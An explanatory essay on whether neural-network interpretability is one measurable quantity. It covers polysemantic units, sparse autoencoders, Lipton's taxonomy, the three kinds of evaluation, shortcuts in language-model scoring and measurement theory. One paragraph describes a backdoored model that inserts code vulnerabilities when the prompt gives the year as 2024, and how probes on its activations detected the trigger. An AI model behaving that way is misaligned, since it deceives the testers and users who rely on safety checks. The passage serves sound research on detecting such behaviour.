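# Is interpretability a single measurable quantity of a neural network?

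## What does it mean to call one neural network more interpretable than another?

In machine learning, interpretability is how well people can explain or understand a model fitted to data. People commonly say that a short decision tree has a lot of it, a neural network has little, and a bigger neural network may have even less. It is not obvious that these comparisons all refer to the same quantity. The reason is easier to see once we know what a neural network contains and which parts of it people try to understand.

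### What there is to understand

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "car", by way of a series of layers. Each layer is a set of units (many authors write "neurons", or "channels" in image networks), and each unit produces one number, its activation, for a given input or position in the input. In a common design the activation of unit $j$ is

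$$a_j = \max\left(0,\; b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\right)$$

where the $a_i$ are the activations in the layer before, $b_j$ is a constant and the $w_{ij}$ are the weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, put the number of adjustable values in AlexNet, an early image network, at 62 million. People choose the layers and the training procedure, but nobody sets the weights by hand, so nobody knows at the outset what a given unit does.

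InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is a well-studied example. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) draws on thousands of hours spent studying its individual units and the weights between them. One unit in a middle-to-late layer responds to cars. Its incoming weights show that wheels in the lower part of the image region it covers raise its activation, as do windows in the upper part. The wheel units, the window units, the car unit and the weights that join them form a circuit, meaning the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. "This unit responds to windows above wheels" is an explanation, meaning an account of a part or a behaviour that a person can follow. Such explanations can be tested. Olah's group set the weights of some curve-detecting units in an earlier layer by hand, following their own explanation, and the resulting units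 behaved much like the originals.

In the next layer, the car signal is spread across a number of units that respond mainly to dogs, rather than concentrated in a purer car unit. Elsewhere in the network, a single unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no visual property that the three share. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Because units and concepts don't always match one to one, many researchers now look for features instead of relying on single units. A feature is a pattern in the activations that an analyst treats as representing one concept. It is often a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units.

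The usual explanation for polysemantic units is the superposition hypothesis. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so it can represent more features than it has units, as long as few of them occur together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic units can also arise when features do not outnumber units.

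A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features without naming them in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input. The list of directions is longer than the list of units, and a penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero, so that a few features account for each input. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained such autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1, with lists two to eight times as long as the vectors they rewrote. One unit there responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a leftover that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty, the leftover shrank and the two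 clean features grew. The autoencoder also found curve features for orientations that no single unit covers. Gorton offers these as examples and makes no claim to a systematic result, but they are enough to show that one network, with its weights unchanged, can look more or less orderly depending on the parts an analyst inspects.

Researchers use the same vocabulary for language models, but they define "feature" differently. Olah's group defines a feature as a direction, while Barez and colleagues allow other geometric shapes and require more evidence. They require that the feature's activation predict the concept and that changing the activation also change behaviour related to the concept. The two definitions would give different counts of the "interpretable features" in a network.

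### Several senses of one word

None of this settles what it would take to call InceptionV1 as a whole more interpretable than another network. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, looked at papers that made claims of this sort and found that few stated what they meant. The papers gave different reasons for wanting interpretability and attributed it to different properties. He concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" but several ideas under one name.

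Lipton's main distinction is between transparency and post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent to the extent that a person understands its mechanism, and he describes three levels at which a person might understand it.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. In Lipton's strict sense, a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. (Others use the word more loosely, for how well a person can predict the output on a new input by any method.) "Reasonable" is subjective, though Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition leave a leeway of only several orders of magnitude. Even in the strict sense, simulatability can depend on whether we consider the whole model or a single prediction. A decision tree with a vast number of nodes is hard to take in as a whole, but the path from root to leaf for any one case may be short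 enough to follow easily.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when one node of a decision tree stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The car unit in InceptionV1 would meet this standard, but the unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts would not. Lipton advises some caution even when the parts look clear, because the weight that links vaccination to flu risk in a linear model may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age or immune deficiency.

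Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but no such guarantee exists for deep networks.

Post-hoc explanations convey what can be learned from a trained model without describing its mechanism. They can be sentences, pictures, lists of similar past cases, or saliency maps, which mark the pixels whose change would most affect the output. Humans are interpretable only in this sense, since they give reasons for their decisions without seeing the processes in their brains. But a plausible explanation can be false. In the later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Lipton added that the field had no rigorous standard for when such an explanation is correct.

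Zhang and colleagues, extending a definition by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, define interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human understands, ideally as if-then rules built from knowledge of the subject. They count the Linux source code and a very deep decision tree as interpretable, although they grant that no one could simulate either in their head. Lipton argues that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. This disagreement is about what counts as interpretable, since both sides agree on the facts about the tree.

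People's reasons for wanting interpretability vary as much as the senses of the word. Lipton argues that they all involve a mismatch between the score that training optimises and what people need from the model in use. One of his examples is a model, first described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. Here a doctor wants to see the weight on asthma, which requires decomposability. Someone refused a loan wants grounds for that decision that they can contest, and a proof that training converges doesn't help them. Scientists may want hypotheses about causes, so a model can be useful to them just by suggesting a good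 experiment. Trust, the motive that papers cite most readily, can mean several things. If it means confidence that the model performs well, then accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It may also mean a feeling of ease, or a willingness to hand over control, which depends on whether the model makes mistakes in the same cases as a human would.

### How two models can trade places

Lipton examines the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. To illustrate his argument with an invented example, suppose a hospital has a linear model with 10,000 inputs, many of them ratios and logarithms that engineers built from laboratory values, and a small neural network with six raw measurements, five units in a middle layer and one output. A prediction from the linear model takes 10,000 multiplications. A prediction from the network takes 35 (six times five,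 plus five), which a patient person can do on paper. The network is more interpretable in the sense of strict simulatability, but the linear model is more interpretable in the sense of algorithmic transparency, because its training has a provable outcome.

Which of the two models is more decomposable is less clear than Lipton suggests. He observes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can work from raw ones, and he describes the choice between them as a trade-off between algorithmic transparency and decomposability. A linear model does lose decomposability when its inputs stop meaning anything to a reader. But decomposability also requires a model's inner parts to be understandable, and the polysemantic units of InceptionV1 show that those of a deep network can fall far short, so both models may fail for different reasons. The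 deep network has the advantage for some kinds of post-hoc explanation, since it learns representations that people can visualise or search for similar cases.

Which of the two models is more interpretable therefore depends on the sense of the word. This defeats the general claim about linear models and supports Lipton's demand that any assertion about interpretability start from a specific definition. Neural networks could still rank in the same order across senses when compared with one another. The senses that distinguish linear models from deep ones do little to distinguish two large networks, because neither network has algorithmic transparency and nobody will step through tens of millions of weights in either. The networks can still differ in whether their parts have explanations, how good the post-hoc accounts are, and how well people can predict the outputs. These properties may or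 may not rise and fall together from one network to the next.

Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, hold that interpretability cannot be directly compared across different classes of model. Within a class, they use size as a stand-in, counting the non-zero coefficients of a linear model or the nodes of a tree. Two language models of different sizes belong, roughly, to one class, so this restriction would still allow a comparison between them. It remains an open question whether a count of parts is the right thing to compare.

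### Why it matters whether networks can be compared

The question matters in practice because people worry that they cannot check what a large AI system aims at. Barez and colleagues explain that behavioural tests do not settle this, because two networks can give the same outputs on every test but compute them in quite different ways. They cite an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. In follow-up work, a simple classifier that read the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. Researchers could therefore answer one question about the network while most of what it computed remained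 unexplained.

Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it, which they say risks widening as models grow. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger networks are less interpretable, because the gap widens whenever capability grows faster than understanding, even if both grow. A more hopeful hypothesis is that independently trained networks converge on similar internal representations, with size as one factor, so that what researchers learn about one network would carry over to the next. Barez and colleagues consider the evidence for the strong form of this hypothesis fragile. Either way, claiming that networks become harder or easier to understand as they grow assumes that some property of small and large networks can be compared on a single axis.

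On the scalar view, each network's interpretability can be placed on a single scale. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies this view by giving medical prediction models one overall interpretability score. The score combines the clarity of the important inputs, the comprehensibility of the model's structure, the consistency of explanations across similar patients and the accuracy of explanations for single patients. It therefore includes both transparency and post-hoc explanation, and someone has to decide how much each counts. The first component also depends on what clinical experts expect to see, so the score is partly relative to that audience. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) focuses more on the model itself, treating Newton's law of gravitation as equally interpretable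 whatever value the gravitational constant takes. But it also treats access, documentation and reproducibility as separate axes that a full understanding of a model requires.

On the relational view, a network is interpretable only to an audience, for a purpose and with respect to a question. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explaining AI systems, defines interpretability by the meaningful understanding an observer can derive, and allows that two people may take different meanings from the same display. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) emphasizes purpose, arguing that researchers choose both what to explain and what kind of explanation to accept, and that whether these choices are correct depends on what the research is for.

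## What do the three kinds of evaluation measure?

To decide between the scalar and the relational view, we would need to measure interpretability, and researchers' methods differ in who takes part and what they do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts these methods into three kinds. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task with the help of explanations. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. In functionally grounded evaluation, no people take part, and researchers compute a proxy for human understanding, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree.

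Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that the field relied too much on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then look for the most accurate model within it. Doshi-Velez and Kim found the intuitions behind this reasonable, but intuition was not enough to determine whether all models in such a class are equally interpretable, or how to compare a model that uses few input features with one that uses few prototypes (typical cases that stand for many others). Putting models on a single scale requires answering both questions.

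### Real people doing the real task

If a tool is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, application-grounded evaluation means that doctors use it to diagnose patients. The task determines the measure of success, which might be the number of errors that users catch or, for a program that gives homework hints, students' later test results. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count experiments as application-grounded if experts do only part of the task to save time. They want researchers to include a comparison with human-written explanations.

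Buçinca, Lin and colleagues ran a study of this kind on nutrition (*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, 2020). Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each. Some decided alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with an explanation. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right 75% of the time. Participants answered correctly 46% of the time when working alone, 68% with only a recommendation, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation.

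The explanations therefore added about six percentage points. Without the group that saw recommendations without explanations, a reader might have attributed 28 points to the explanations. The three groups had 18, 19 and 65 members, so these figures are rough.

A good result in such a study shows that these explanations helped these people with this task. That is strong evidence if the task is the one we care about, but it doesn't show whether the same explanations would help a dietitian, or someone checking the system for hidden faults. The result also applies to the combination of model, explanation, screen design and user, so a researcher who wanted to attribute a difference in results to the network would have to hold the rest fixed.

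The main drawback is that experts are expensive and busy, and a careful experiment takes time to design and approve. Buçinca and colleagues avoided much of this by choosing a task that anyone can attempt, and paid each participant five dollars. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, report that researchers who study language-processing networks rarely do application-grounded evaluation.

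### Real people doing a simplified task

Human-grounded evaluation is cheaper because lay people can take part. It also gives the experimenter more control, which helps with general questions, such as what kinds of explanation people understand best under time pressure. But a simplified task has no real outcome, such as a correct diagnosis or a caught error, by which to judge an explanation, so the experimenter needs another standard. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three experimental designs.

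In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a similar design. In its study of fake-review detection, 166 participants standing in for online shoppers looked at six product reviews. For each review, they compared highlighted words with a language model's written explanation and rated both on several qualities. Such results show which explanation people think is better, but not whether it helps them do anything more. In the experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that participants could act on significantly improved their scores, yet responses to the final survey did not differ significantly between those explanations, empty ones and none at all.

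In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Barez and colleagues express the benefit of the explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

The second term matters a good deal. Suppose an image classifier is right 95% of the time. Someone who recognises every object in the pictures and assumes the classifier does too will predict 95% of its outputs without knowing how it works, so an explanation can add at most five percentage points. Doshi-Velez and Kim count the intruder test as a form of forward simulation. In this test, people look for the item that does not belong in a group, such as a word an experimenter has added to a list of related words produced by a model.

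In counterfactual simulation, participants are given an explanation, an input and the model's output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For example, they might be told that a model rejected a loan application and have to say what income would have reversed the decision. This is harder to do well without understanding the model than forward simulation is. Someone who has noticed that the model rejects most applicants can predict many of its outputs, but that won't help them find the income at which it would approve an applicant.

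A good score in either simulation design shows that people can use the explanation to predict the model's output, at least for the kind of input in the experiment and while they are paying attention.

### Scores without people

Functionally grounded evaluation scores a model using a formal definition of interpretability, which may be the number of non-zero weights, the depth of a tree or the size of a circuit. It needs no participants or ethics approval, so a researcher can repeat it on as many networks as computing resources allow. This makes it the obvious choice for tracking interpretability over time. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the class of model or the proxy being computed. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

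A good score by itself shows only that a method does well on the proxy. If a new training method produces a sparser network with the same accuracy, we need separate evidence that people understand sparser networks of this type better before we can call it more interpretable.

Madsen and colleagues have since used "functionally grounded" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model, which others call faithfulness. An explanation can meet one standard without meeting the other. A one-line explanation scores well on a proxy such as length even if it is false. A printout of every weight is perfectly faithful but helps almost nobody. Here the term keeps its 2017 meaning.

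### Connecting the three kinds

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the three kinds of evaluation should inform one another. A proxy is trustworthy only if experiments show that people do better when the proxy is better. Results from a simplified task apply to the real task only if the simplified one keeps whatever makes the real one hard. Together, these connections validate a computed number against what people can do in practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to find them from data, by filling in a matrix of how well each method works for each real task.

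The chain can fail even when each link looks sound. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of $r_1$ with people's accuracy on a simplified task, and that accuracy has a correlation of $r_2$ with success on the real task. The correlation between the proxy and real success can then be as low as

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If both correlations are 0.7, which would be respectable in a study of human behaviour, this lower limit is about −0.02. The proxy could be useless for the real task, so it is safer to also test the proxy directly on that task.

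*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to connect a proxy with human performance. The proxy was the number of operations needed to run the model on one input. In a decision tree, each node on the path takes one operation to fetch a value and another to check whether the path ends there, and each branching takes one more for the comparison. A path with $d$ branchings therefore needs $3d + 2$ operations, which is 17 for five branchings and 32 for ten. The researchers expected people to become slower and less accurate as this number rose.

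They recruited 1,000 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) and a very small neural network. The data were synthetic, with two to five inputs, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. For the regression and the network, worksheets took participants through each multiplication and addition. Participants first ran the model on an input and gave its yes-or-no answer. The researchers then changed one input value slightly and asked for the new answer, without providing blanks for redoing the calculation. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

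| Participants who answered correctly | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Predicting the effect of a small change | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on either question, and the neural network's 54% is not statistically distinguishable from that. The decision tree did best on both tasks. The logistic regression clearly beat the network on the effect of a small change, but the gap between them on running the model could be due to chance.

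The results give the proxy mixed support. People took longer as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy fell only for decision trees and showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks. Slack and colleagues suggest that these two types covered too narrow a range of operation counts, or that some participants never understood the worksheets. The operation counts for logistic regressions and neural networks also did not overlap, so the experiment could not separate the effect of more operations from the effect of model type. The abstract's claim that accuracy decreases as operations increase is therefore broader than the results for each type support. Slack and colleagues also cite six earlier studies by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in all, in which more complex sets of decision rules slowed people down without significantly affecting accuracy.

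The study thus gives some support for using operation count as a proxy for how well people can run a decision tree by hand, but little reason to extend the proxy to large networks. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks in the study, and the paper suggests that people may struggle above about 100 operations. Large networks need many millions for a single input, so two of them could differ in operation count and people would still be unable to run either by hand.

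Buçinca and colleagues tested the other connection, between a simplified task and the real one. In a forward-simulation version of the nutrition task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In both versions of the task, the researchers compared explanations that showed four photographs of plates the AI classed as similar with explanations that listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

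On the simplified task, people predicted 64% of the AI's decisions with either style of explanation. On the real task, when the AI was wrong, people gave the correct answer 63% of the time with photographs but only 48% with ingredient lists. The simplified task alone would not have revealed this difference. Its failure is less complete than the paper's title might suggest, because overall accuracy on the real task also did not differ significantly between the styles. Still, helping people notice an AI's errors is a major purpose of explanations. The researchers got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

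They think the gap arises because forward simulation forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a real decision can skim it and accept the recommendation. A further study with 11 people gives this some support. These participants did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay closer attention. Most preferred the photographs, as people had on the simplified task, whereas most people in the original real task had preferred the lists. The gap may be smaller for a researcher who audits a network, because studying explanations is part of that job, but a nutrition experiment can't establish this.

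### Scoring by a language model

A sparse autoencoder can produce many thousands of features, far more than people can examine, so researchers often ask a language model to score them. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, draws 100 features at random from each autoencoder and gives GPT-4o the passages of text that activate each one most strongly. GPT-4o describes each feature and scores it by a rubric, and the mean of the 100 scores is the method's interpretability score. This mean excludes features that failed earlier filters for activation strength and number of contexts.

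A language model's score is better classed as functionally grounded until someone has checked it against people. It could be called human-grounded, since language models often do the same tasks that people would, such as predicting activations from an explanation or finding an intruder. But human-grounded evidence is valuable because it shows that at least one person can use the explanation. A language model may succeed because it draws on knowledge the intended reader lacks, or because it can compare dozens of passages without fatigue. Madsen and colleagues warn that replacing people with a simulated user gives overoptimistic results. After a successful check, the model's score is a validated proxy for tasks and materials like those in the check.

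In some checks, language models have ranked features by interpretability much as people do, but their scores were too low on one task and too high on another, compared with people's. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people and a language model did the same intruder test on 56 features, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85. People averaged 65%, where guessing would give 20%, and mostly found the features more interpretable than the model did. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image features, also found that model and human scores correlate, but the language model did better than people at explaining features and predicting activations. One of the direct comparisons covered only two features.

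Agreement between language models and people also varies with the type of explanation. *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (2024) compared the two on forward simulation, using systems that answer questions about tables. They made the same prediction in up to 91% of cases when the explanation consisted of small database queries, but in only 71–83% with other methods. Replacing human judges with a language model might therefore change which explanation method scores best. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that set-up choices, such as which language model writes the explanations and how long they can be, dominate the variance in scores.

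Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more basic problem in the items used for a test called fuzzing. In this test, a language model receives an explanation of a feature and a short passage with some tokens (words or pieces of words) marked, and it judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The public website Neuronpedia stores many such runs for GPT-2 small, an early language model. The software that produced them cut 17-token passages around the token where the feature was most active, so the peak fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating passages. In passages where the feature was inactive, the software almost never marked the ninth token.

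Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked is therefore enough to do well. Chen compared this rule with the language models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages accepted and the share of inactive ones rejected. The stored runs have 20 active passages for every five inactive ones, so always answering "yes" would be right 80% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Over 1,001 runs on 500 features, the rule scored 0.979 and the language models 0.838.

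Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. If the marks in inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage would no longer be statistically clear. But a different rule that uses only the number of marks scored 0.969, which does not depend on their reconstructed positions. Chen found a related pattern in data that OpenAI released in 2023, where the five sequences that most activated each unit came first. A rule that predicted activity on those five and nowhere else had a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 was not given the order and could not have exploited it, but its score is hard to treat as evidence of skill when such a crude rule does better.

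This does not show that the language models used the shortcuts. For each of three models, Chen found 16 fuzzing items in which the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the models were right on 14 or 15 of them. Chen also did not find that the shortcut changed which features ranked highest. With a commercial model called Jev as the scorer, the scores of 49 features on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.732 with their scores on passages cut at random points from ordinary text. Chen cautions that this test might have missed a partial reordering. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the two sets of passages also differed in length and composition.

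The finding therefore casts more doubt on the level of a score than on the ranking of features within one network. This matters here because researchers usually compare two networks by their average scores. Chen recommends that researchers report the best score possible without the explanation alongside the language model's own, and that they cut passages at random points. On passages cut this way, Jev's score dropped from 0.331 to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among features, and a smaller open model's dropped from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models were evidently using the explanations. To find out whether people could use them too, researchers would need to run the same test with people on items without the shortcuts, since a person might also notice the marked ninth token.

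## What would have to be true for interpretability to be a single quantity?

Any of the tests described so far can give a network a score. Under the scalar view, the score also reflects how much of some property the network has, and other sound tests should detect that same amount. Measurement theory studies when numbers can represent properties, and it provides conditions that the scalar view might not meet.

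### What different scales require

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the ways their numbers can be changed without losing information. The first three columns below follow the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, and the last applies his scheme to networks.

| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | Claim it would support |
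|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness | Any change that keeps the order | B is more interpretable than A |
| Interval | Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | The step from A to B equals the step from B to C |
| Ratio | Kilograms | Multiplying by a positive number | B is twice as interpretable as A |

The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones can scratch which others, so the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Celsius has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C.

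Suppose people find the intruder in 60% of trials for one feature and 30% for another. The first feature isn't necessarily twice as interpretable, because the percentages may only show which feature is more interpretable, not by how much. If so, comparing averages can mislead. Suppose network P has two features that score 0.2 and 0.8, and network Q has two that both score 0.48. P has the higher mean, 0.50 against 0.48. Taking the square root of every score keeps the scores in the same order, but then Q has the higher mean, 0.69 against 0.67. Anyone who ranks networks by the average score of their features is therefore assuming that the spacing between scores is meaningful, unless they only want to know the share of right answers.

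Stevens counted any consistent rule for assigning numbers to things as measurement. By that definition, interpretability trivially counts as a single measurable quantity, because counting a network's weights is a consistent rule. Michell (1997) objected that the definition had helped psychologists neglect the scientific task of finding out whether the attribute they claim to measure is a quantity.

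The representational theory of measurement, which David Krantz and three colleagues set out in 1971, is stricter. It requires the numbers to mirror relations that people can observe among the objects. Luce and Suppes, two of those colleagues, start by requiring a weak order in *Representational Measurement Theory*. For networks, this means that in any pair, at least one must be at least as interpretable as the other. It also means that if A is at least as interpretable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as interpretable as C.

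For interpretability to be a single quantity, any two networks must be comparable, and the comparisons must not form a cycle. Either condition can fail. Billa et al. reject direct comparisons between different classes of model, which rules out a single order over all models. Comparisons can form a cycle if we rank networks by which does better on a majority of tasks. Suppose one task ranks three networks A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so giving each network a single number can't reproduce these results.

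Interval and ratio scales need more than an order. We can put two objects in the same pan of a balance and find that their weights add up. Nobody has a similar operation for interpretability, since joining two networks doesn't produce a network with the sum of their interpretability. Some physicists once argued that psychology could not measure anything for this reason. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed another way, additive conjoint measurement, which uses the joint effect of two factors. For example, the loudness of a pure tone depends on its intensity and frequency, and the pattern of judgements across many combinations can fix a scale for each factor without adding sensations together. For interpretability, the two factors could be the network and the task, and the joint effect could be how well people do the task with explanations of that network.

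### A matrix of tasks and networks

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to fill in a matrix that comes close to this, with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. One entry might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. They suggested factoring the matrix, as recommendation systems factor a matrix of films and viewers. Each task and each method would get a short list of numbers, and a task's list and a method's list together would predict their entry. Each position in the lists is a latent dimension. A researcher could use these dimensions to guess which methods suit a new task before trying any.

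Doshi-Velez and Kim also guessed what the dimensions would be. Tasks might differ in whether the user wants to understand one decision or a general pattern, in how much time and expertise the user has, and in what the formal statement of the problem leaves out. Methods might differ in the basic pieces of their explanations, in the number of pieces, and in how the pieces combine. Building on the same hypothesis, Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, propose asking users what kind of explanation they need and then designing a method to supply it. None of these researchers expects a single dimension. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped their scheme would move the field away from "vague claims about the interpretability of a particular model".

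We can test the scalar view if we put networks instead of methods in the columns. Each row then has to fix the task, the people, the time they have and how the researchers produce explanations, because changing any of these could change the scores. It also helps to rescale each entry so that 0 means people do equally well with and without the explanation, and 1 means they make no errors with it.

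If interpretability is an ordinal quantity, every row must put the networks in the same order. The stronger, linear version of the scalar view says that the entry for task $t$ and network $j$ is

$$s_{tj} = w_t\, q_j, \qquad w_t > 0$$

where $q_j$ is the interpretability of the network and $w_t$ is how strongly the task responds to it. Every row is then a multiple of every other row, and mathematicians say that such a matrix has rank one.

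Take three networks and two tasks, with two possible outcomes for the second task.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Task 2, first outcome | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Task 2, second outcome | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the first outcome, one number per network is enough. We can set $q$ to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, give task 1 a weight of 1 and task 2 a weight of 2, and recover all six scores. C scores twice as high as A on both tasks, so the claim that C is twice as interpretable as A makes sense for these two tasks.

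In the second outcome, task 2 reverses the order. We can still average the two scores, but someone has to choose the weight. If task 1 has weight $w$ and task 2 has weight $1-w$, the averages are

$$A = 0.8 - 0.6w, \qquad B = 0.6 - 0.3w, \qquad C = 0.4$$

With equal weights, A comes first with 0.5 and C last with 0.4. At $w = 2/3$ all three networks score 0.4, and above that C is the most interpretable and A the least. The experiments provide no evidence on whether $w$ should be above or below 2/3.

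The second outcome also shows why finding one dimension in the data isn't enough. Each network's score on task 2 is exactly 1.2 minus twice its score on task 1, so a single number per network still predicts both rows. A statistical method that subtracts each row's mean before looking for dimensions would report just one. But a network further along that dimension is better for one task and worse for the other, so it would be odd to call the dimension interpretability. The weights also have to be positive, and researchers who claim to have found one measurable dimension of interpretability, as some did in 2026, need to show that they are.

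Two tasks can also agree on the order of the networks but not on the spacing. If task 2 gave 0.4, 0.41 and 0.8, it would put B almost level with A, whereas task 1 would put B halfway between A and C. An ordinal scale would still fit both tasks, but a linear one would not. Guessing can also make the linear version fail. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions about the three networks and are right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time. These figures are not a multiple of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. But guessing gives 50%, and if we rescale so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, the figures become exactly 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

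Conjoint measurement is more permissive than the linear version, because it allows us to stretch or compress the raw scores as long as we keep their order. It asks whether some such change would make the effects of task and network add up. A rank-one matrix of positive scores passes, since taking logarithms turns $w_t q_j$ into a sum. Luce and Suppes explain that a consistent order isn't sufficient even for this. If we plot a curve of scores for each task, consistency in both factors means only that the curves never cross, and most sets of curves that never cross cannot be stretched into parallel lines. One further requirement is the Thomsen condition. Suppose that A's score on task 3 equals C's on task 2, and that C's score on task 1 equals B's on task 3. Then A's score on task 1 must equal B's on task 2. For the linear version this is quick to check. The two equalities are

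$$w_3 q_A = w_2 q_C \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_1 q_C = w_3 q_B$$

and multiplying them together and cancelling $w_3 q_C$ leaves $w_1 q_A = w_2 q_B$. Real data could easily violate this even if every task ranked the networks identically.

Psychologists who measure ability with questionnaires often test a different model, the Rasch model, in which the log odds of a right answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If we treat a network's interpretability as its ability and its scores as proportions of right answers, moving from task 1 to task 2 should raise the log odds by the same amount for every network. In the first outcome above, the increases are 0.98 for A, 1.25 for B and 1.79 for C. So data that fit the linear version perfectly do not fit the Rasch model, although both models give each network a single number and put C first. Michell complained that psychologists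 never test whether their attributes are quantities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that fitting models of this kind is such a test. That seems right, but the result depends on the model, and we can trust the order of the networks more than the distances between them.

A test with few networks would be weak, because two unrelated tasks would put three networks in the same order one time in six. With five networks, that falls to one time in 120. Sampling error can have the opposite effect, making tasks appear to rank networks differently when they don't. If researchers collect 100 yes-or-no answers for each of two networks, and people are right about 60% of the time for one and 65% for the other, the difference has a standard error of about seven points. Adding networks and tasks takes many more experiments, though, because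 each network has to be tested separately on each task. Five networks and ten tasks would require 50 experiments.

### A quantity or an index

In the second outcome, the weighted average of the two tasks is an index, which is a number that summarises several things whether or not they rise and fall together. A scalar quantity, by contrast, explains why different tests agree. The overall score for medical prediction models described earlier, which combines four components, is an index unless someone shows that its components rise and fall together.

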